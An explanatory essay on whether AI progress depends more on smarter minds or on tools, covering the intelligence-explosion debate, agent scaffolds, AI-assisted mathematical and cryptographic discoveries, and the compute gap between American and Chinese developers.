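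François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, applied similar ideas to AI in a 2017 essay, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that a mind is only useful together with a body, an upbringing and a culture. As evidence, he says that children who grow up without human contact never fully develop human abilities, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have equally exceptional power over the world. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the essay's boldest argument, that out of billions of human brains, none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. Chollet expects civilisation as a whole to design one eventually, and expects the resulting AIs to contribute to civilisation as people do, without suddenly overtaking it.

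The argument about billions of brains is weak. It shows that one human lifetime isn't enough to design a greater intelligence, but an AI company could run a huge number of copies of its best model, and they could share everything they learned. Together they would be more like a small civilisation than a single brain. As a collective brain, they would be large and could pass on knowledge almost perfectly, but they would probably lack variety, since copies of one model tend to have the same ideas.

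Chollet doesn't deny that systems can improve themselves, but says in the interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Chollet's 2017 essay gives physics as an example. Chollet judges that physicists made about as much progress between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, although they had far better tools in the later period.

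### Instruments before discoveries

If tools drive progress, new instruments should appear shortly before major discoveries. Alexander Krauss, who studies how science works, looked for this pattern in *Redefining the scientific method* (2024). He examined 761 discoveries, including most of the famous ones in history and every one that won a Nobel Prize in science up to 2022. A quarter involved no experiment and about a fifth tested no hypothesis, but all of them used what Krauss calls sophisticated methods or instruments. That category includes mathematics, so the result is weaker evidence for the importance of tools than it sounds. Roger Penrose's proof about black holes counts, for example, although it came from reasoning alone.

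The timing of discoveries is better evidence. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), a study of over 750 major discoveries, finds that about one in six involved reported luck. These lucky discoveries usually came soon after somebody had built a powerful new tool, and other researchers with the same tool could have made them. For instance, X-rays were discovered with an electrical discharge tube, and the first planet outside the solar system with an advanced spectrograph. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) makes a similar case about the origins of more than 350 fields. But both studies start from successes, so they don't show how many new tools led to no discoveries.

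Krauss (2026) reports in *Discovery tools* that ten tools, including the electron microscope, the laser and PCR (a method for copying DNA), each led to at least four later Nobel-winning discoveries. Their inventors were generally trying to overcome a flaw in an earlier tool. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge, which separates particles by spinning them, because the best microscope for studying them was too limited. His student Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules with electricity, because the ultracentrifuge was also limited.

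However, most of the ten tools cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money, and one or two people made each of them. To invent PCR in 1985, Kary Mullis needed a test tube, a few reagents and a source of heat. Thousands of other chemists had the same things but lacked the idea, which is good evidence for the mind model. A supporter of the tool model could reply that the reagents came from decades of biochemistry. Eight of the ten inventors had trained in more than one field, and most were little known at the time, which suggests that they succeeded by combining existing knowledge rather than through rare genius.

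AI might also be good at inventing instruments. *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026), Nature's review of Krauss's book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), suggests this could be AI's most important contribution to science. If so, a shortage of good instruments would hold AI back less than it has held people back, at least where the instruments are cheap to build.

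### Shared data, code and benchmarks

Machine learning has its own shared tools. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) credits the field's speed to three habits: researchers publish their data, publish code that others can run, and compete on public challenges with a fixed dataset, a fixed scoring method and a leaderboard. He calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility". Minutes after hearing about a new result, a researcher can rerun the experiment, change something and share the outcome, so good ideas spread with little effort.

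Donoho thinks that progress would have been similar without deep learning. Its rise began in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in recognising images. He thinks that if another method had won, it would have attracted the same billions of dollars and improved in much the same way. Public challenges had already been improving older methods for decades, for example in recognising fingerprints, faces and speech.

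Researchers in other fields find it harder to build on each other's work than machine learning researchers do. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites an analysis of published psychology research in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses could be reproduced. But machine learning researchers face obstacles too. According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), only a third of researchers share their data, and even fewer share their code.

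Machine learning also had far more money and computing power than psychology, so comparing the two fields can't show which advantage mattered. Donoho estimates that the world's computing power grew roughly 10,000-fold after smartphones appeared. Protein structure prediction is a more useful comparison. Researchers in that field had shared data and a regular public contest, CASP, from 1994, but performance jumped only when deep learning arrived more than twenty years later. The contest made it easy to recognise the jump that deep learning produced.

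Donoho's account has also become less convincing since 2023. The leading AI companies now publish little about how they train their models, yet progress has sped up. These companies may have become large enough that they don't need to exchange work with outsiders. Thousands of employees can share the same code, data and tests, so each company has something like frictionless reproducibility in-house. If so, shared knowledge might matter as much as Donoho says, even when it isn't public.

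### The case for better minds

The classic argument for the mind model dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Chollet's essay quotes the passage in full.

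Good moves quickly from designing a machine to having one. A chip design is of little use until somebody builds a factory to make the chip, and that takes materials, energy and other machines. Vinding's objection is strongest for hardware. An AI that improves only its own software doesn't need a factory, although it would still have to test its ideas on existing chips.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended the mind model in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), mainly by replying that Chollet's arguments would also rule out human beings. Chimpanzees depend on their bodies and surroundings too, and no chimpanzee genius has come close to building a rocket, but it doesn't follow that people can't reach the moon. Albert Einstein's brain was neither a hundred times larger nor ten thousand times faster than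 anyone else's, so we can't infer much from his achievements about what such a brain could do.

Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. It started with none of the knowledge people had built up over many centuries, and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. Chollet could fairly answer that Go is unusually easy to learn alone, because the rules never change, a computer can simulate the whole game, and every game has a clear winner. Researchers seldom get such quick and reliable feedback.

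Yudkowsky also doubts that people become much more capable by thinking as a group. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four strong players. Speech is a slow way for people to combine their thinking, and software could exchange information much faster. But Kasparov had studied generations of other people's games, so he too drew on knowledge built up by many people.

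Yudkowsky's longer work on the subject, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), examines how much extra ability comes from extra investment in thinking. Some of its evidence comes from evolution. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection favours a bigger brain only when the benefits outweigh the extra energy use. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and Yudkowsky infers that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, probably because the brain was making better use of it.

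Muthukrishna and Henrich explain the same growth differently. They argue that bigger brains became more valuable because there was more to learn from other people, and that what people learned, such as cooking, supplied the calories bigger brains needed. They add that this process was more likely to begin among ancestors who were already good at learning on their own. Together, these explanations suggest that brains and culture each made the other more useful. They don't cover what would happen if minds improved a great deal and nothing else changed.

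Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, with computers no faster than before, AI might progress 50 times as fast. If instead the computers became 1,000 times faster, he guesses that progress would speed up by a factor of 5 at most. Progress would then rise as thinking speed to the power 0.57, and as computer speed to the power 0.23 or less. Even Yudkowsky therefore expects bottlenecks to waste most of the extra thinking speed, though a 50-fold speedup would still fit 50 years of progress into one year.

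### How well Vinding's premises hold up

Vinding is probably right that brains have changed little in 20,000 years, but this is weak evidence about what better minds could do. Unchanged brains can't explain why technology changed, but improving them might still have had an enormous effect. Vinding also says there were thousands of times as many people in 1500 as in 20,000 BC, so much of the progress that seems to come from accumulated tools may come from more people having ideas. AI could add thinkers much faster than births ever did.

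The premise about narrow superhuman abilities is also true, but Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows why little follows from it. If machines instantly do a share p of some work, the whole job goes 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Automating half the work only doubles the speed, while automating 90% makes the job 10 times as fast and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Decades of superhuman arithmetic could easily have produced modest growth because people still had to do everything else, and the last few tasks to be automated could matter far more than the first.

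Amdahl's law can equally support Vinding, because machines that think well may not speed up the slowest part of a job. If that part is building a power plant or waiting for a drug trial to end, better thinking will hardly help. AI research involves less such work than most industries, because researchers mainly write and run programs. The tool model is therefore more convincing for the economy as a whole than for AI software.

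Slower economic growth is better evidence, but Vinding's opponents can partly explain it by slower population growth. World population growth has fallen from about 2% a year in the 1960s to around 1%, which directly accounts for a little under half of the slowdown in economic growth. Kremer studied a feedback loop in which better technology fed more people, who came up with more ideas. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its profits on running more AI researchers.

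Vinding replies that each person now produces fewer innovations than in the past, and that AI workers need hardware, which is also improving more slowly than it used to. The figures on innovation come partly from a count of discoveries in a 1993 book by Isaac Asimov. The book probably leaves out recent discoveries whose importance wasn't yet clear, so the real decline may be smaller.

The evidence on hardware has changed more. Vinding noted that the fastest supercomputer was about ten times slower than the trend from 1993 to 2013 implied. Since then, the world's total AI computing capacity has begun doubling every seven months. Companies achieved most of this growth by buying more chips and some by making chips better, but an AI system that does research can use capacity from either source.

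In 2023, Vinding made the more specific forecast that the abilities of large AI models would probably improve more slowly within a few years. He cited an extrapolation in which, soon after 2026, the largest models would cost more than the American economy produces. He also noted that memory chips weren't keeping up with processors and that high-quality training text seemed likely to run out by 2026. Progress sped up instead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's best model could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and of 12 hours two years later, a 180-fold increase.

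Vinding had nevertheless identified real problems. Memory is still scarce, text from the internet is running short, and training compute couldn't keep growing as fast as it had before 2018. Developers found ways around these limits, such as synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky had said in the reply to Chollet that intelligent agents would often do this. But the developers also had far more chips, money and staff than in 2023, so their success doesn't show that better thinking was enough. The world economy also hasn't sped up as AI has. Vinding seems to have underestimated how quickly machines would take on skilled mental work, but may still be right that the rest of the economy will change gradually.

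### Tools that do the research

Anthropic writes in its article that large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", as a believer in the tool model might, but its conclusion is nearly the opposite of Vinding's. Anthropic is responding to critics who say that AI can't drive progress because people still choose which problems to work on. According to Anthropic, great insights such as the Transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic says AI can already do much of this work, and if research rarely depends on genius, AI can do most of it without having genius.

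Vinding also counts brains and software as tools, and so has trouble rejecting this conclusion. By that definition, an AI that improves itself is another case of tools improving tools, and the definition doesn't limit how fast this can happen. The limit has to come from the other tools an AI needs and how much it depends on them.

But Anthropic's remark is also a problem for anyone who expects an explosion. The resources it mentions determine how many experiments a company can run at once and how soon it gets the results. Most of them are chips, which better software doesn't supply. Anthropic accepts much of this, since it expects the pace of fully automated research to depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

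The tool model predicts that AI and the wider economy will keep improving gradually, in line with existing trends. As machines take over more of the thinking, bottlenecks such as chips, energy, experiments and physical equipment will increasingly limit progress, and no single advance will remove them all.

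## What AI systems gain from tools and human help

Researchers can run the same AI model with different tools and compare the results, whereas they can't rerun the history of science without the microscope. The measured differences range from almost nothing to a nearly fourfold change in the success rate.

### How a scaffold works

A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so it can write a program but can't run it. The scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, runs the program for it. Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The scaffold sends the model a description of the bug and a list of commands it may use. The model replies with a command, such as a search for the faulty file. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then reads everything so far and writes its next command. Later commands might open the file, change a line and run the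 tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the text, and the model can try something else. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps.

Researchers call the simplest version of this loop ReAct. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial scaffolds add special tools for reading and editing files, a way to shorten the history when it gets too long, a to-do list, and written instructions that the model can load when needed. Many scaffolds also use subagents, which are extra copies of a model that each take on part of the task.

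Being able to check an answer and try again is probably worth more than any of these additions. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts and a reliable check picks out the correct ones, 50 independent attempts give a 92% chance of success. Without a check, the model has to submit a single attempt, so the chance stays at 5%. A check that also accepts 5% of the wrong answers is much less useful, because only about half of the answers it accepts are right. In practice, models tend to repeat their mistakes, so extra attempts help less than this calculation implies.

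Results on real software also suggest that AI systems gain from tools. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that, on its set of difficult programming tasks, agents had about twice the odds of success when they ran tests after their last edit. This held for all three models in the analysis. Some of the difference may arise because an agent that is close to a solution is more likely to get as far as testing it.

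### What a tool is worth in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that most techniques for improving a trained model raise its performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. One example is Toolformer, a small language model that could use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Teaching Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1% of its training compute.

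These gains are narrower than those from a larger training run. A calculator, for example, doesn't help a model write an essay. Davidson and colleagues also took their data from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single figure.

Some of the techniques save training compute by using much more inference compute. An agent based on GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, but it used about 80 times as much inference compute as GPT-3.5 would have needed to answer directly. A company that is short of chips would still have to find the compute for that kind of improvement.

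A check that takes little compute can also improve training. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a small model learned from programming solutions written by a larger one. Its success rate rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when the solutions were unchecked, and to 38.2% when a Python interpreter checked them first, which more than doubled the gain.

### The same model in different scaffolds

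Developers now train models to use tools from the start, and recent studies mostly compare one scaffold with another. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports results on a smaller version of that test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses simulated customer service for a shop, and *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests whether models follow a bank's rules of conduct.

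| Study | Task | Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Fixing bugs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Fixing bugs | Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Fixing bugs, smaller set | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 68% |
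| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Fixing bugs, smaller set | GPT-5 | 12% | 46% |
| *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | Customer service | GPT-4o | 40% | 67% |
| *The Harness Is the Model* | Banking rules | Qwen3.8-flash-next | 82.1% | 93.6% |

The 34-point gaps come from comparing a scaffold made for programming with a general-purpose one, so they mostly show how much a badly suited scaffold can lower scores. The 27-point gap in the customer service test is a difference of four tasks out of only 15. In the banking test, another model did about equally well in all five scaffolds.

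Differences between good scaffolds are much smaller. In February, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Neither coding product gave its model a longer time horizon than METR's own fairly simple scaffolds did.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes 0.3% of the variation in success to the scaffold, compared with 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. These shares make the effects look smaller than they are. If half of all runs succeed and two scaffolds are equally common, a 0.3% share means their success rates differ by 5 or 6 percentage points. By the same calculation, a 2.7% share means a difference of about 16 points between two models. A better scaffold can also save compute. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another, so it could solve about twice as many tasks on the same chips with the second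 scaffold. Another model, GLM-5.3, used about the same number of tokens per solved task in every scaffold.

Adding parts to a scaffold doesn't reliably help. Hu and colleagues built a modular scaffold and switched its components on one at a time, on tasks where a model had to write a whole program. Dedicated file tools and subagents designed for the task helped most consistently, while shortening the history and adding general-purpose subagents could make results worse. All the components together raised two models' scores by 7.4 and 6.2 points.

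Researchers disagree about whether better models will make scaffolds less important. Hu and colleagues found that a complex scaffold's advantage over a minimal one in bug fixing fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 points with a stronger model. But on more open-ended work, only the stronger models could make good use of a complex scaffold.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before running the experiment that the most capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. The test questions required web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, by 28 points, more than for any other model. The change falls to 14 points if runs spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures instead of being left out. The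 simplest scaffold also had slightly different tools from the other two. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points, so a model's sensitivity to the scaffold doesn't depend only on its capability.

The results are compatible if scaffolds matter less once a model has nearly mastered a type of task. A model that already fixes three-quarters of the bugs in a test has little left to gain. People then give it harder work, where the scaffold matters again.

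The scaffold can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely the rankings of the same models matched across different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means close agreement. The score was 0.85 on one benchmark but only 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark.

The model also matters. In the survey's figures, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in the same scaffold raised the share of bugs fixed from 49.0% to 73.2%. That gain is slightly larger than the gap between the worst and best scaffolds for the older model. But these studies only compare scaffolds that let the model act in some way. A model that couldn't open a file or run a program would fix hardly any of these bugs, so the comparisons understate what tools contribute in total.

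### Two discoveries and what went into them

Benchmarks use problems whose answers somebody already knows. Two results from 2026 show what AI needed to find something new.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages so that the recipient can tell who sent them. Its designers, some of them at Leiden University, meant it to withstand future quantum computers, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate for a US standard, and nobody had put it into use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that an attack found with AI had greatly weakened it.

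| | Riemann hypothesis | HAWK |
|---|---|---|
| People | A number theorist who guided the approach | A researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, but no expertise in this kind of cryptography |
| AI | Claude | Claude Mythos Preview, running as several agents |
| Tools | Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics | Python and the mathematics program Sage |
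| Earlier work | Published mathematics, including an OpenAI result from October 6 | Published cryptography papers |
| Time and cost | About six weeks | About 60 hours and $100,000 |
| Result | A proof of 17 million lines | Effective key size cut roughly in half |

Alpöge contributed a great deal to the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his account. Alpöge planned to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he found the right setting to try this on the full problem. Claude then took over more and more of the work, including in areas of mathematics that Alpöge didn't know well.

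The researcher on the HAWK project mostly managed the project, advising the agents on how to keep track of their ideas and which software to use for checks. Running several agents helped because one rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical.

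Nobody repeated either project without the person or without the tools, so the cases can't show exactly how much each contributed. But the Riemann proof needed Lean, because a version in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no human referee could have checked.

### Where checking is cheap

Establishing that the proof was correct took about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled the proof, two programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers went through the steps. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check that found no errors. Anthropic staff then used Claude to rewrite the proof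 in about 76,000 lines, and this version also passed.

Anthropic notes that understanding a new proof well enough to trust it can take mathematicians months or years. Translating proofs into Lean was also slow until AI could do it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that in September, Claude translated the proof of Fermat's last theorem into Lean in 11 days with limited human guidance.

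A computer check doesn't explain why a proof works. Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof in the style of ordinary mathematics, with help from three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the draft still depended on 13 statements that it didn't prove. Mathematicians who want to use the new ideas elsewhere will need this kind of explanation, and writing it takes longer than checking the proof in Lean.

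Even within cryptography, some results are much easier to check than others. The researchers could run the HAWK attack on a computer and see that it worked. In the same project, Claude found a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. That attack is still far too slow to run, so people had to check the reasoning. Claude found it in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who weren't cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Specialists might have been quicker. Still, AI had sped up the discovery so much that human checking became the slowest part of the work.

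### Where checking is slow

In biology, materials science and medicine, researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether an idea is right. They also need experiments, and Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up only the reasoning. If a biologist takes a week to plan an experiment and the cells then need three weeks to grow, an AI system that plans it in an hour shortens the cycle from 28 days to about 21, so research goes only about a third faster.

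A laboratory with enough space could run many experiments at once, and an AI system that chose them well would need fewer. This helps a lot when the experiments don't depend on each other. When each one builds on the last, researchers still have to wait three weeks for every step. In materials science, a chemist has to make a promising compound before anyone can measure it, and a battery material also has to survive many charges. Medical trials are slower still because researchers need permission, willing patients, and enough time to see whether the treatment works and is safe.

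Connecting AI to laboratory robots removes some of the delay. A robot can work through the night, although it can't make a chemical reaction finish sooner. Davidson and colleagues describe an early example from 2023, in which Boiko and colleagues connected several copies of GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot. Given a short request, such as making ibuprofen, the system searched the web for a procedure, read the equipment manuals, and wrote the code that controlled the robot. It could also interpret the results and correct errors in its own code. The system made several substances, but it still wrote instructions for people to do some of the work by hand. Ibuprofen is a well-known drug, so making it shows that an AI system can carry out a procedure, but not that it can discover a new medicine.

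AI systems sometimes benefit from slow experimental work that researchers have already done. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Biologists can now use its predictions in place of some experiments, but similar shortcuts in other fields will need similar collections of measurements.

### Whether people are contributing less

In the summer of 2026, people contributed very little to some AI discoveries. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on the related question of how many of the numbers the hypothesis describes can be proved to obey it. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), staff encouraged Claude to believe in itself after an initial run failed. Claude then worked for a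 day and a half with about 60 subagents. Two Anthropic mathematicians later examined the result.

The AES work followed a similar course. Claude ended its first runs by reporting that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and a researcher replied that models give up too easily and need more prompting. Claude then rewrote its own scaffold to look for new ideas. Over the three days that led to the main discovery, the researcher sent only three more substantive messages. Claude did much of the scaffold design and selection of ideas that people used to do.

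The Riemann proof came later and needed more human help, probably because the problem was so much harder. The human share shrinks for problems of a given difficulty, but people then use AI to attempt harder ones, so the share doesn't shrink from one discovery to the next. Most of these examples come from Anthropic, which has more reason to publicise its successes than its failed attempts.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. This already looks close to true for mathematics and much of programming. AI research is harder to test because some experiments take a lot of compute and give ambiguous results.

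Tools matter in every field, but they are much harder to get in some than in others. Lean was essential to the Riemann proof, and anyone can download it for free and run as many copies as their computers allow, which isn't possible with a laboratory or a group of patients. Access to the outside world is therefore more likely to be the bottleneck in biology and medicine than in mathematics. The scaffold studies can't show how much more likely, since they cover only work done on a computer.

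## Whether skill and know-how can make up for fewer chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. Chinese developers read the same papers as American developers but have far less compute, so comparing the two groups' models is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether skill can replace chips. The comparison is imperfect because the groups also differ in money and customers, and some Chinese companies have found ways around the restrictions.

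The first rules limited both how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then designed a chip for China, the H800, that calculated about as fast as its leading H100 but exchanged data less than half as fast. The US government banned the H800 a year later, and has since alternately tightened and loosened the rules. Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries until November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres with advanced American chips now need a licence to provide significant compute to companies based in China. Most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

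American developers probably have about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. China isn't short of electricity. Huawei's campus at Horinger, one of the country's largest AI sites, may have up to 286 megawatts for computing hardware, or 30% as much as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. But Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do much less computation per watt.

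### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gave V3 a combined score of 94.1 on four benchmarks, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Meta had used about 11 times as many chip-hours, 30.8 million, to train Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, which have faster connections between chips.

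The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, though many people took it for the whole cost of the model. DeepSeek's report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, so the final run used about 4% of them.

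The figure for the final run is credible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule (6 × parameters × tokens) training took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. The main training stage took 2.66 million chip-hours, which works out to 343 trillion calculations a second per chip, or 35% of the H800's top speed at 16-bit precision. Well-run training often does slightly better, so DeepSeek didn't need any undisclosed chips for this run.

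V3 has 671 billion parameters but needs few calculations for its size because it is a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster and take less memory than the usual 16-bit ones. It also compressed the model's stored record of earlier text. To cope with the H800's slow links, DeepSeek sent each token to experts on at most four machines and kept the chips calculating while data travelled between them. American companies with faster links had less reason to do this work. V3 is therefore very good evidence that skill can make up for slow connections, and somewhat weaker evidence that it can make up for fewer chips.

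On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such model, o1-preview, 130 days earlier and the full o1 46 days earlier. OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning made o1 better at reasoning, but it kept the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek already had a suitable method, which it had published in February 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes the model more or less likely to produce each answer according to

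advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Comparing the answers with each other saves a lot of compute, because older methods needed a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well the answers would score. The method still needs a base model that gets some answers right, as V3 did.

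This training used no worked examples of reasoning, and it raised V3's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then added some examples and further rounds of training to produce R1, which scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again excluding the earlier research.

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. Liang also guessed that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, and attributed the gap equally to weaker model designs and training and to less efficient use of data. On that view, Chinese companies lacked both chips and know-how, and could improve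 only the know-how by themselves. A year after V3, DeepSeek still attributed its model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute, and said in its report on V3.2 that it planned to use more.

### The gap at the end of 2026

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, now come from Chinese companies, so how far they trail the best closed models is a fair measure of how far China is behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on October 23, 52 days after a closed model first reached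 its score.

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi, when it came out, scored 55 on a current index from the company Artificial Analysis. That put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. No open model had come so close to first place before.

Other measures show a longer lag. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its Capabilities Index since January 2026. In cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a lag of 4 to 7 months for slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Future cyber comparisons may be harder to interpret. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot deliberately reduced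 the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests. Raschka also notes that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The real lag is therefore probably longer than three months but still under a year.

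### Explaining the small gap

Talented researchers are clearly part of the explanation. V3's design solved hard engineering problems, and Liang told 36Kr that the team behind the previous model was mostly recent graduates of Chinese universities and included nobody who had returned from abroad. Amazon's experience also suggests that chips aren't enough. Amazon owns one of the world's largest AI data centres, although Anthropic uses it, and is almost certainly no shorter of chips than Moonshot. Yet Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi.

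But talent depends partly on chips. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that many Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher pay, talented colleagues and much more compute. Export controls may therefore deprive China of researchers as well as chips, and some of the lag that looks like an effect of scarce compute may come from having fewer researchers.

Published ideas helped every follower. DeepSeek didn't have to invent the Transformer or mixture-of-experts models, and its own papers then spared others some work, partly by describing two approaches to reasoning that it had tried without success. If publication were the main explanation, though, the lag should have grown steadily as American companies became more secretive. The evidence is mixed. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found the smallest lag around the release of R1, but the lag AISI measured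 in cybersecurity has shrunk since then. The knowledge that something is possible also spreads without a paper, as it did with o1.

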